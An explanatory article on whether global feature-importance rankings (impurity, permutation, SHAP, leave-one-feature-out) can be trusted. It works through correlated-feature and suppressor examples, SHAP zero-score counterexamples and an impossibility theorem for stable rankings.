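# Can global feature-importance rankings of black-box models be trusted?

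## How global importance rankings are computed

A global importance ranking gives each input, or feature, of a predictive model one number and sorts the features by that number. The quantity the model predicts is called the outcome. For a model that predicts loan defaults, income might come first, then age, then years at the current address. The ranking is global because each number describes the model over a whole population of cases, whereas a local explanation covers a single prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant.

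People use these rankings because many accurate models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can see from the fitted model how the features lead to the prediction. In a short linear equation, each coefficient gives the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit. An average of several hundred decision trees has no such coefficients, and *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) describes computing importances as a classic way to learn something about it. People often use the rankings to decide what to do next. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of geneticists who use them to pick, from a large set of markers, the few that help to predict a disease. If the wrong markers rank highest, the follow-up work goes to the wrong genes.

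### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree predicts by a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether income is below 30,000 and, if so, whether age is below 25. Each test sits at a node and splits the cases there into two groups. A group with no further split is a leaf. The prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training cases in its leaf, or the majority class if the outcome is a category. The training algorithm builds the tree greedily. At each node, it tries features and cutpoints and keeps the split that makes the outcomes within the two new groups most alike.

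For example, four cases have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a feature x, and their outcome y is 3x, so 3, 6, 9 and 12. The variance of y (the average squared distance from its mean, 7.5) is 11.25. A cut between x = 2 and x = 3 leaves two groups with a variance of 2.25 each, a drop of 9. A cut between x = 1 and x = 2 lowers the variance by only 6.75. The algorithm therefore cuts in the middle first, and two more cuts then isolate every case.

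Single trees are unstable, meaning that a small change in the training data can produce a quite different tree. Ensembles largely solve this problem by combining the predictions of many trees. The two main kinds of ensemble differ in how they build the trees.

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the random forest, whose trees are grown independently of one another. For each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample by picking cases at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the data set. Some cases therefore appear several times and others not at all. The algorithm grows the tree on that sample, considering only a random subset of the features at each node. The forest averages the trees' predictions or takes a majority vote. According to *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015), the standard R package grows 500 trees by default and, for numerical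 outcomes, considers a third of the features at each node.

Each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the cases, called the tree's out-of-bag cases. These can serve as test data, since one can compare each case's true outcome with the predictions of only those trees that did not train on it. Breiman argued that this removes the need to set data aside for testing.

Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence. In the squared-error version from Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), the algorithm starts by predicting the mean for every case, computes the remaining errors, fits a small tree to them, adds that tree to the model, and repeats. With the four cases, the starting prediction of 7.5 leaves errors of −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. A tree with one split predicts −3 for the lower two cases and +3 for the upper two, which leaves every error at 1.5 in size, and the next tree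 is fitted to those errors. In practice the algorithm adds only a fraction of each tree's prediction; Friedman used a tenth in the worked data examples. No tree means much on its own, because each one corrects the sum of all the trees before it.

### Impurity importance

Impurity is a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a node are. For a numerical outcome it is usually the variance. For two classes with shares p and 1 − p it is usually the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), which is zero when all cases in the node belong to one class and largest when the classes are equally common. The gain of a split is the impurity of the node minus the average impurity of the two groups below it, with each group weighted by its size. Impurity importance adds up these gains, feature by feature:

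importance of j in one tree = Σ (N(t) / n) · gain(t), over all nodes t that split on j

N(t) is the number of training cases in the node, and n is the number in the whole tree. A feature's score in a forest is the average of its scores across the trees. In the four-case tree, the first split covers all the cases and contributes 9. The two lower splits each cover half the cases and reduce the variance in their nodes by 2.25, so each contributes 1.125. The total is 11.25, which equals the variance of y.

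In any tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, the gains add up to the full variance of the outcomes in the training sample, whichever features supplied the splits. The score, also called mean decrease in impurity (MDI) or Gini importance, therefore divides a fixed total among the features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, point out that this remains true when every feature is pure noise. They trace the underlying weakness to the use of the same training data both to build the tree and to score its splits. One consequence is that the score tends to favour features with many possible split points.

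Impurity importance is a by-product of training. It uses the structure of the fitted trees and the training data and requires no new predictions, so it adds almost no computation. It is defined only for trees. Friedman extended it to boosting by averaging the scores over the sequence of trees, while conceding that the motivation was "based purely on heuristic arguments". He reported the square root of the sum, so scores from a boosted model and a forest may not be comparable.

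### Permutation importance

Permutation importance starts from a finished model of any kind. First measure the model's error on a set of cases. Then shuffle the values of one feature among those cases, leaving the other features and the outcomes where they are, and run the same model on the altered cases. The rise in error is the score:

permutation importance of j = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

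L is the measure of error, f is the model, and xᵢ′ is the i-th case with its value of feature j replaced by a shuffled one. If a feature has no effect on the predictions, shuffling its values does not change the error.

If the model for the four cases is f = 3x, it predicts perfectly. Swapping neighbouring values changes the column to 2, 1, 4, 3 and the predictions to 6, 3, 12 and 9, against true outcomes of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each prediction is off by 3, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 9. The rise depends on the shuffle. It is 45 if the column is reversed, 0 if every value stays in place, and 22.5 on average over all 24 possible orders. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the general rule for linear models: the expected rise, summed over the cases, is twice the squared coefficient times the sum of the feature's squared distances from its mean. For the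 four cases that is 2 × 9 × 5 = 90, or 22.5 per case.

A single shuffle of a small data set gives an unreliable importance score. One feature of one model scored anywhere from 0 to 45, depending on the shuffle. The usual remedy is to average over several shuffles. A useless feature can also score slightly below zero if the model happens to predict a little better after the feature is shuffled.

After growing each tree, Breiman's original procedure shuffled one feature among that tree's out-of-bag cases, ran the cases down the tree and recorded the votes. At the end, it compared the forest's error rate on the shuffled cases with its error rate on the intact data. For other models, analysts shuffle the feature in a held-out test set or, less safely, in the training data. Either way, the calculation requires the fitted model and some cases with known outcomes, but no retraining. According to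 *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025), permutation and impurity importance are the two most widely used global scores for random forests.

### Mean absolute SHAP

SHAP began as a local method. It takes one prediction, measures how far it lies from a baseline, which is the average prediction, and divides the difference among the features. The rule for the division comes from game theory, where Shapley values share out the winnings of a team among its players. Put the features in a random order and reveal their values to the model one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the prediction at the moment its own value appears, and its SHAP value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. As a formula, for d features:

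φⱼ(x) = (1/d) Σ (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)) / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Analysts get a feature's global score, the mean absolute SHAP, by averaging its absolute SHAP values over many cases. In the four-case example, the baseline is 7.5 and the SHAP values of x are −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. These values average to zero, but their mean absolute SHAP is 3.

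Computing v(S) is difficult because a fitted model cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so the absent features need substitute values. There are two conventions for choosing them, both defined in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025). Interventional SHAP draws the values from the absent features' marginal distribution, using cases picked at random from the whole population regardless of the known features. Observational SHAP draws them from the conditional distribution given the known features, using only cases that match the known values.

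The two conventions agree when features are independent, but can differ a great deal when they are not. Suppose the four cases also include a second feature z that is an exact copy of x, while the model is still f = 3x and ignores z. For the case x = z = 4, the prediction is 12, which is 4.5 above the baseline. Under the interventional rule, x gets the full 4.5 and z gets nothing, because changing z never changes the prediction. Under the observational rule, learning that z is 4 also reveals that x is 4, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets the full 4.5. Averaged over both orders, each gets 2.25. Over the four cases, the interventional scores are 3 for x and 0 for z, and the observational scores are 1.5 each. Anyone who reads a SHAP ranking as a description of the model therefore needs to know which rule produced it, since only the interventional rule reliably gives zero to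 a feature the model does not use.

Interventional SHAP is more common in practice, mostly because sampling from a conditional distribution is hard. Calculating it exactly for a model with d features still involves 2^d sets of features, more than a million when d is 20, so software generally uses approximations or shortcuts specific to trees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call SHAP by far the most widely used explanation method in science and cite uses from geoscience to psychiatry.

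Computing mean absolute SHAP requires the fitted model and a sample of cases from which to draw replacement feature values, but not the outcomes. The score measures how much a feature moves the predictions, whether toward the true outcomes or away from them.

### Leave-one-feature-out importance

The most literal way to find out what a feature contributes is to delete it and train the model again. Leave-one-feature-out importance, often abbreviated LOCO (for "leave one covariate out"), is the difference in error between the two models, preferably on cases that neither trained on:

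LOCO importance of j = error of the model trained without j − error of the model trained with all features

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an idealised version of the same idea, assuming unlimited data. A feature's importance is the lowest expected error that models in a given class can reach without the feature, minus the lowest they can reach with it.

Without x, the best prediction for the four cases is the mean, 7.5, which gives a mean squared error of 11.25, half the permutation score for the same feature. Permutation gives a higher score because the original model still uses the shuffled values as if they were correct, and its predictions are then worse than predicting the mean.

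Because z is a copy of x, a model retrained without x can use z in its place, and one retrained without z can use x. The error stays at zero in both cases, so LOCO gives both features a score of 0, although either one predicts the outcome perfectly. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) identifies this retraining step as the source of the score's sensitivity to correlated features. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since it requires one additional training run for every feature. Hooker and Mentch describe a variant that shuffles the feature before retraining instead of deleting it, which keeps the number of features the same and still leaves the new model nothing to learn from the column.

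The four-case model now has an impurity importance of 11.25 (for the fully grown tree), a permutation importance of 22.5, a mean absolute SHAP of 3 and a LOCO importance of 11.25. SHAP is in the units of the outcome and the others are in squared units, so comparing the raw numbers across methods is pointless. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I* (2026), a study of what sets the sizes of galaxies, computed impurity importance, two forms of permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP, and had to rescale each before comparing them. Even after rescaling, the scores can rank the same features differently when every calculation is exact.

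### Two questions and three tests

A reader may want a ranking to show which features a particular model relies on or which features carry information about the outcome in the world. The first matters to someone auditing or debugging the model, while the second is normally what a scientist wants to learn, using the model only as a tool. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) calls the first "machine learning" importance and the second "population" importance.

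With x and its copy z, the questions have different answers. The model f = 3x relies only on x, but in the world x and z are equally informative. The second question also has two readings, because each feature is highly informative on its own but adds no information once the other is known. MCML's *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a research summary from a machine-learning centre in Munich, calls these unconditional and conditional association, and quotes the statistician Fiona Ewald and colleagues as saying that no single score can reveal both.

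Breiman ran into the problem in the paper that introduced permutation importance. In a diabetes data set with eight features, the second feature had the highest score by far, followed by the eighth and then the sixth. A forest trained on only the second feature had an error rate of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all eight. Adding the eighth feature lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked sixth lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to the eighth feature carrying some of the same information as the second. The ranking may have described the forest accurately, but a doctor who used it to choose a second measurement would have picked the eighth feature when the sixth would have reduced the error more.

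The question a score addresses is not always obvious. *LOCO-AdaMP* treats LOCO as a way to measure machine-learning importance, whereas MCML recommends it for finding conditional associations in the data. The second reading seems better, at least for the plain version of the score, because LOCO gives zero to x in the example above even though x is the only feature the model uses. Using any score to draw conclusions about the world also requires an extra assumption about the model. As Friedman stated at the outset, importances can be informative about the underlying relationship only to the extent that the model at least roughly reproduces it.

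Researchers have three main ways to test whether a ranking can be trusted. One is to test for bias by checking whether a score systematically favours some kinds of feature regardless of their true relevance. Strobl and colleagues did this using what they call a null case, in which they generated data with no relationship between any feature and the outcome, so any consistent preference had to come from the method. More generally, a null feature is one that is irrelevant under a stated definition of relevance. Raskutti and colleagues stress that relevance must be defined first, because a feature can be irrelevant under one definition but relevant under another.

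Researchers can test a ranking on simulated data where they know each feature's true importance. In an early example from Friedman's paper, the outcome depended on ten features with coefficients of size 1 to 10, plus noise as strong as the signal. The boosted trees ranked all ten in the right order in each of ten random samples. This was an easy case because the effects were linear and the features were uncorrelated.

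The remaining test is stability, or how little the ranking changes when the data are resampled, the model is retrained or the values are only reshuffled. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating any permutation analysis with several random seeds before interpreting it. Stability is the only one of the three tests that works on real data without knowing the true answer, but Raskutti and colleagues warn that a conclusion can be perfectly stable and still concern the wrong notion of relevance.

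## What mathematics says a ranking can and cannot mean

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish five ways in which a feature can be irrelevant: functional, marginal, conditional, risk-based and causal. A small example shows how they differ. Two features, X1 and X2, each follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The outcome Y is X1 plus random noise unrelated to either feature. The model is f = X1, the best possible prediction of Y from the two features.

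### Five kinds of irrelevance

A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing its value never changes the prediction, whatever values the other features have. This depends only on the model. X2 is functionally irrelevant because f does not contain it.

A feature is marginally irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the outcome, so that knowing this feature alone does not help predict the outcome. X2 is not marginally irrelevant, because it is closely correlated with X1 and therefore predicts Y quite well on its own.

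A feature is conditionally irrelevant if it doesn't improve prediction once all the other features are known. X2 is conditionally irrelevant because only the noise is left to predict once X1 is known, and X2 doesn't help predict the noise.

A feature is irrelevant in the risk-based sense if the best model in some class performs equally well without it. This is the idealised leave-one-feature-out comparison from the previous section. X2 is irrelevant in this sense too, because f does not use it.

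Finally, a feature is causally irrelevant if intervening to change it would not change the distribution of the outcome. In the example, X2 may or may not be causally irrelevant. Changing X2 changes Y if X2 drives X1 and X1 drives Y, but not if X1 drives X2 or a third factor drives both X1 and X2. All three arrangements can produce exactly the same data and the same model, so we cannot distinguish them with a score that uses only the data and the model.

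Raskutti and colleagues work out conditions under which some of these notions agree. Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random. Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide, for the function that generates the outcome, if there is no noise, the function is smooth enough and the other features do not determine the feature's value. Most real data sets violate at least one of these conditions, since outcomes are noisy and tables often contain several versions of the same measurement.

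Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide only if the class of models is rich enough and the measure of error is sensitive enough. Suppose the outcome is the square of a feature A, and the table also contains a column B that holds A squared. B carries no information beyond A, but a linear model cannot square A, so B is relevant to the error of linear models. The opposite mismatch can occur with squared error, which a model minimizes by predicting the average outcome for given feature values. A feature that affects the spread of outcomes but not their average carries information about the outcome, yet has no effect on the lowest squared error a model can reach.

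These distinctions remain even when the features are independent of each other. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, so both are marginally irrelevant. But the two together determine it, so each is conditionally relevant. Independence guarantees only that a conditionally irrelevant feature is also marginally irrelevant.

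The choice of notion matters when someone audits a model for discrimination. Raskutti and colleagues point out that the standard fairness criteria require a protected attribute, such as sex, to be irrelevant in different senses, to the prediction rather than to the outcome. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of sex, which is marginal irrelevance. Equalised odds requires this independence among people with the same true outcome, which is a conditional version. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on sex would not change the prediction, which is causal irrelevance. A low importance score for sex could be good evidence that a model meets one criterion and no evidence that it meets another.

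### Five scores for one correlated pair

The example is simple enough to calculate each score exactly, assuming unlimited data and squared error.

For permutation importance, replace the value of X1 in each case with a value X1′ from a random other case. The noise contributes equally to the error before and after, so the rise in error is the average squared difference between X1 and X1′:

permutation importance of X1 = E(X1 − X1′)² = 1 + 1 = 2

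E stands for the average over the population. Shuffling X2 changes no prediction, so its score is 0. The correlation of 0.9 does not affect either number.

Shuffling, however, creates cases with a high X1 and a low X2, which hardly ever occur in the real data. The formula f = X1 is still correct for these cases, but a fitted forest has to extrapolate, which means predicting for combinations absent from its training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, consider unrestricted shuffling flawed because of the resulting errors.

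Conditional permutation importance avoids such cases by shuffling a feature only among cases that are alike in the other features. Among cases with the same X2, the variance of X1 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The average squared difference between two such values is twice that:

conditional permutation importance of X1 = 2 × 0.19 = 0.38

The score for X2 is again 0.

Leave-one-feature-out importance is the rise in error when the model is retrained without a feature. Without X1, the best prediction is 0.9 · X2, which misses the part of X1 that X2 cannot predict, so the error rises by 0.19. Removing X2 does not raise the error, so its score is 0.

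The conditional permutation score, 0.38, is twice the leave-one-feature-out score, 0.19. Hooker and Mentch prove that this ratio holds, apart from a small sampling error, for any least-squares linear model whose features depend on each other linearly. Both scores shrink towards zero as the correlation approaches 1, while the permutation score stays at 2. The small scores are misleading as a measure of what the two features contribute jointly, because removing X1 and X2 together raises the error by 1, more than five times the sum of their separate scores. Hooker and Mentch regard removing or shuffling correlated features in pairs, and then retraining, as the most reliable check they know of for this effect.

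SHAP starts from the average prediction, which is 0 here. Under the interventional rule, revealing X1 moves the prediction from 0 to x1, whether or not X2 is already known, and revealing X2 never moves it. The SHAP values are therefore x1 for X1 and 0 for X2. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the mean absolute SHAP is about 0.80 for X1 and 0 for X2.

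The observational rule gives a different answer because X2 is a clue to X1. Someone who learns x2 first will expect a prediction of 0.9 · x2. Learning x1 then moves the expectation the rest of the way, to x1. If x1 comes first, x2 adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives:

φ1 = ½ · x1 + ½ · (x1 − 0.9 · x2) = x1 − 0.45 · x2

φ2 = ½ · 0.9 · x2 + ½ · 0 = 0.45 · x2

The variance of φ1 is 1 + 0.45² − 2 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.3925, so its standard deviation is about 0.63. Multiplying each standard deviation by 0.80 gives a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.50 for X1 and 0.36 for X2. The model does not use X2, but X2's score is more than two thirds of X1's.

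| Score | X1 | X2 | Kind of irrelevance it comes closest to measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | Functional |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0 | Functional and conditional combined |
| Leave one feature out | 0.19 | 0 | Risk-based |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.80 | 0 | Functional |
| Mean absolute SHAP, observational | 0.50 | 0.36 | Marginal and conditional combined |

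Of these, only leave-one-feature-out importance matches its notion of relevance exactly; the others match more loosely. With unlimited data, it is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant in the risk-based sense, although the result still depends on the class of models.

Permutation importance is the least clear case. Raskutti and colleagues mention it alongside leave-one-feature-out importance when they define risk, but group it with the functional methods in their simulations. It is zero for any feature the model ignores, but it can also be zero for a feature the model uses. Suppose the model is f = X1 + c · W, where W is a standard normal variable unrelated to everything else and c is a nonzero constant. Every prediction depends on W, but shuffling W replaces one irrelevant number with another, so the average error on new cases stays the same. W has a permutation importance of zero,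 while its mean absolute interventional SHAP is 0.80 times the size of c. Someone looking for features that the model should not be using would want the SHAP score here, because permutation importance only detects uses that affect accuracy.

A feature has nonzero conditional permutation importance only if the model uses it and the other features do not already reveal its value. A score of zero could mean that either condition fails, and the score alone does not show which.

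The table omits impurity importance because f is not a tree. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that impurity importance has no single target, and this pair of features suggests why. A forest that follows the usual rule of trying a third of the features at each node would consider only one of the two, chosen at random. About half its splits would have to use X2, so X2 would receive a substantial score even though it is conditionally irrelevant. The division of credit thus depends on a setting of the training algorithm as well as on the data.

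Researchers disagree about which SHAP convention is better. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, favour the observational rule because they think the interventional one puts too much weight on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistics of the data. The best argument for their view comes from features that are exact copies of each other, such as x and z in the previous section. The models 3x and 3z make the same prediction for every case that can occur, yet the interventional rule ranks the features in opposite orders for the two models. It is odd for two models' explanations to conflict if no real case can distinguish them. But an auditor who asks whether a lender's formula uses sex is asking about the algebra, and the observational rule could give sex a high score even if the formula does not contain it. The interventional rule therefore seems better for describing a particular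 model, though its ranking may depend on details that never affect a real prediction.

Enouen and Liu also offer a test for when to trust SHAP. They prove that SHAP is enough to settle every question about a set of candidate models only if those models have no interactions between features. They advise training a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. If this model matches the accuracy of the black box, they say, SHAP explanations can generally be trusted.

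The correlated pair passes this test because the model f = X1 is already additive, yet observational SHAP still gives 0.36 to a feature the model ignores. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's own theory, in which redundancy between correlated features is a kind of interaction, and they prove that an additive model can represent functions that contain it. Passing the test is therefore weak reassurance when features are correlated, although failing it is a good reason for caution.

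### Features that only cancel noise

Now suppose that the analyst cannot measure X1 directly but can measure D and M = X1 + D, where D is an independent disturbance that also follows a standard normal distribution. The model f = M − D recovers X1 exactly. D has no relationship with the outcome, but without it the model could not remove the disturbance from M. Statisticians call a feature like D a suppressor variable.

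All five scores are positive for D:

| Score | M | D |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 2 | 1 |
| Leave one feature out | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, observational | 0.63 | 0.28 |

In the leave-one-feature-out score, removing D raises the error by 0.5, because the best prediction from M alone is M/2, which leaves half the variance of X1 unexplained. Removing M raises the error by 1, because the best prediction from D alone is the mean.

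Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that D should not count as important. In their example, a measurement such as a blood marker reveals a disease but has a different normal level in men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees sex near the top of the ranking may wrongly conclude that it is associated with the disease, or even causes it. They therefore propose, as a minimum requirement, that a method should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically dependent on the outcome. When they trained linear classifiers on simulated images with known suppressors, most of the methods they tested, including SHAP and permutation-based scores, could not separate the suppressors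 from the features that met this requirement.

Some methods meet this requirement, including the linear activation pattern, which for a linear model scores each feature by its covariance with the model's prediction. The covariance of D with M − D is zero, so D, which has no association with the outcome, scores zero as required. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for a range of methods on a two-feature classification problem and finds that the pattern method gives the suppressor exactly zero, while several others do not when the features are correlated. However, the pattern method can also give a high score to a feature that the model does not use. In the original pair, where f = X1, the covariance with the prediction is 1 for X1 and 0.9 for X2.

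In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, D is marginally and causally irrelevant, but relevant in the functional, conditional and risk-based senses. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the ranking should measure. A hospital deciding what to record should keep D, because its predictions would get worse without it, but a researcher looking for correlates of the disease should not follow it up.

As a general definition, though, Wilming and colleagues' requirement is too strict. In the two-coin example, neither coin alone is statistically dependent on the outcome, so the requirement would forbid any method from calling either coin important, even though the pair completely determines the outcome. Their concern about readers is still sound, and a simple precaution is to check the association directly in the data before describing a highly ranked feature as associated with the outcome.

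### When a SHAP score of zero is wrong

The interventional rule gives zero to every feature the model ignores, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a model can also use a feature whose mean absolute SHAP is exactly zero. People often discard features with low mean absolute SHAP because they assume the model ignores them.

Their counterexample has two features whose values always lie on a ring in the plane. The function being explained changes with the first feature as one moves around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, so its mean absolute SHAP value is also zero.

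The explanation lies in how SHAP fills in absent features. With two features, the SHAP value of the first one is:

φ1(x) = ½ · (v(1) − v(none)) + ½ · (f(x1, x2) − v(2))

Here v(none) is the average prediction. To compute v(1), SHAP holds x1 fixed and takes the second feature from random other cases. To compute v(2), it does the reverse. On a ring, a middle value of one feature occurs only with a high or low value of the other, so many of these mixed cases fall in the hole or outside the ring. The function's values there never affect a real prediction, but they affect v(1) and v(2). If those values are chosen suitably, the two halves of the formula cancel at every real point. More generally, people can build models so that an importance summary hides a feature the model relies on.

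A zero does show that a feature can be discarded if the value is zero at enough points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as all the combinations formed by letting each feature take any of its possible values independently of the others. For the ring, this includes the hole and the corners. They prove that a feature's interventional SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on that feature there. Since the extended support contains all the real cases, the feature is then safe to discard for those too.

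In the proof, the SHAP value is A − B, where A is the weighted average of all the terms in which the feature is present and B is the average of those in which it is absent. B cannot depend on the feature. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, A equals B, so A cannot depend on the feature either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that one can recover the original function from A without introducing a dependence on a feature absent from A, so the function cannot depend on the feature either. This recovery requires knowing A on the whole extended support, so the argument fails for the ring alone.

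The remedy is to shuffle every column of the data table independently and compute the mean absolute SHAP on the shuffled table. This requires no change to the SHAP software. Shuffling breaks the relationships between features, so the cases spread over the extended support. The guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values, apart from an error term for the finite sample. It holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true values poorly.

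The guarantee is much weaker for scores that are small but not zero. For a function with values between 0 and 1, d features and a column-shuffled score of at most ε, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some function without the feature has a mean squared difference of at most d² · ε from the original. With 20 features, the bound is 400 · ε. A constant prediction of 0.5 ignores the feature and always has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if the score is below 0.25/400, or about 0.0006. The mean is also taken over shuffled cases, and real cases may make up only a small part of them.

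Shuffling can also make a feature look necessary when it is not. Suppose x and z are exact copies and the model is 1.5x + 1.5z. An equivalent model could drop either one, but both get substantial scores on the shuffled table, because it contains rows where x and z differ, which never occur in the real data, and the model responds to each separately. Shuffling therefore protects against discarding a feature that the model needs, but keeps some that it does not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the shuffle as a correction for people who already use SHAP to remove features, and do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for that purpose.

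Two other results limit what one can conclude from SHAP values, though both concern explanations of single predictions. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider methods, including SHAP, whose values add up to the difference between the prediction and its baseline, and whose values for a sum of models are the sums of the values for each model. They prove that, for reasonably flexible classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for instance how its prediction responds to a change in a feature. In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) study classifiers simple enough for exact logical analysis. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction,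 and prove that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

### When equally good models disagree

A ranking can describe one model perfectly and still not survive a second training run. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that under certain conditions this is unavoidable. They start with any global score and three properties that one might want from a ranking:

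- It is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model under consideration.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, it places one above the other.

The theorem is that no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model if two of the models order some pair of features oppositely. To prove it, suppose feature j has a higher score than feature k in model f but a lower score in model g, and a ranking has all three properties. Because the ranking is complete, it places one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it also places j above k for g. But k has the higher score in g, so a ranking faithful to g must place k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places k above j instead, the same argument applies to f.

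The proof does not depend on how well the models predict. If one of the two models were poor, the theorem would be of little interest, because an analyst could discard that model. A second result gives conditions under which the two models predict equally well. Suppose that exchanging the roles of j and k leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged, and that for every model in the class, the class also contains the version with j and k exchanged. Then for any model that gives the two features different scores, the class contains another model with the same expected error that ranks them in the opposite order. Both models belong to what researchers call the Rashomon set, the set of different models that predict an outcome about equally well.

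Suppose X1 and X2 are as before, but the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise. The models 1.1 · X1 + 0.9 · X2 and 0.9 · X1 + 1.1 · X2 each have a mean squared error that exceeds the best model's by 0.1² × 0.2 = 0.002, where 0.2 is the average squared difference between X1 and X2. This is negligible compared with the 3.8 units of variance that the two features explain, and few real data sets would be large enough to detect it. The interventional SHAP scores are 0.88 for X1 and 0.72 for X2 in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

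In the original example, however, the outcome depends on X1 alone, so the features are not interchangeable. A linear model that relies on X2 more than on X1 must have an error at least 0.05 above the minimum. If the noise has a variance of 1, that is a 5% increase, which a large enough test set would detect. If an analyst accepts only models with errors less than 0.05 above the minimum, they will all rank X1 first. Correlation alone therefore does not make a stable ranking impossible. Stability depends on how strong the correlation is, how similar the features' contributions are and how much loss of accuracy the analyst will tolerate. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets to see how often rankings flip in practice, and their findings are in the section on retraining.

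The core theorem is proven. It has a short proof and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, that assumes only the opposite orders. The numerical claims in the same work are less secure. The best known is that, in gradient boosting, the score of the dominant feature in a correlated group exceeds the others by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This result relies on added assumptions about how boosting behaves, including that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it and that a particular formula gives the number of splits for the feature the first tree chooses. Lean confirms that the factor follows from these assumptions, but it cannot confirm that real boosted trees satisfy them.

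Caraker and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the formula often predicts the ratio of split counts poorly. At a correlation of 0.9, it gives a ratio of 5.26, but the measured ratio was 1.99 for boosted trees with a single split each, 1.30 for trees of depth 3, 1.90 for depth 6 and 2.49 for depth 10. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 1.10, which is too low for all four depths and far below the 2.23 measured at depth 10. They propose a corrected formula that fits single-split trees much better, and describe their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Even that description may be generous for the deeper trees, where the ratio hardly changes with the correlation. For random forests they argue, less formally, that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. This would make the scores of interchangeable features nearly equal, but it would not determine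 their order.

The natural response to the theorem is to give up completeness. A ranking could tie j and k, or it could be a partial order that places both above some third feature without comparing them to each other. Caraker and colleagues themselves take this approach, averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features.

Whether a tie escapes the theorem depends on what "faithful" means. Under the definition above, a faithful ranking must place j above k if j has the higher score in the model. A tie is therefore unfaithful to both f, where j scores higher, and g, where k scores higher. This definition also makes completeness unnecessary for the contradiction, because a stable ranking faithful to both models would have to place j above k and k above j, which is impossible. Ties help only under a weaker definition, in which a ranking is faithful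 as long as it never reverses a model's order. Caraker and colleagues later use something like this weaker definition when they measure unfaithfulness by how often a ranking places two features in the opposite order from a model. A tie is never unfaithful by that measure, because it places neither feature above the other.

The weaker definition is reasonable for a claim about a whole set of models. If equally good models disagree about j and k, a scientist has no grounds for saying that either matters more, so a tie is correct. But this definition can leave little to report. If a table contains ten interchangeable measurements of the same thing, a ranking that reverses no model's order could leave all 45 pairs of them tied. Averages over a finite number of models are also almost never exactly equal, so an analyst needs a threshold for declaring a tie, or a statistical test with its own error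 rates.

When a claim is about only one model, reporting two features as tied discards correct information. A bank that must explain the decisions of its deployed model can report that model's ranking, and a twin model with the opposite order does not make the report false. The bank needs the ranking to be stable only if it retrains the model or presents the ranking as a fact about borrowers.

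## Simulations that test for bias towards certain kinds of feature

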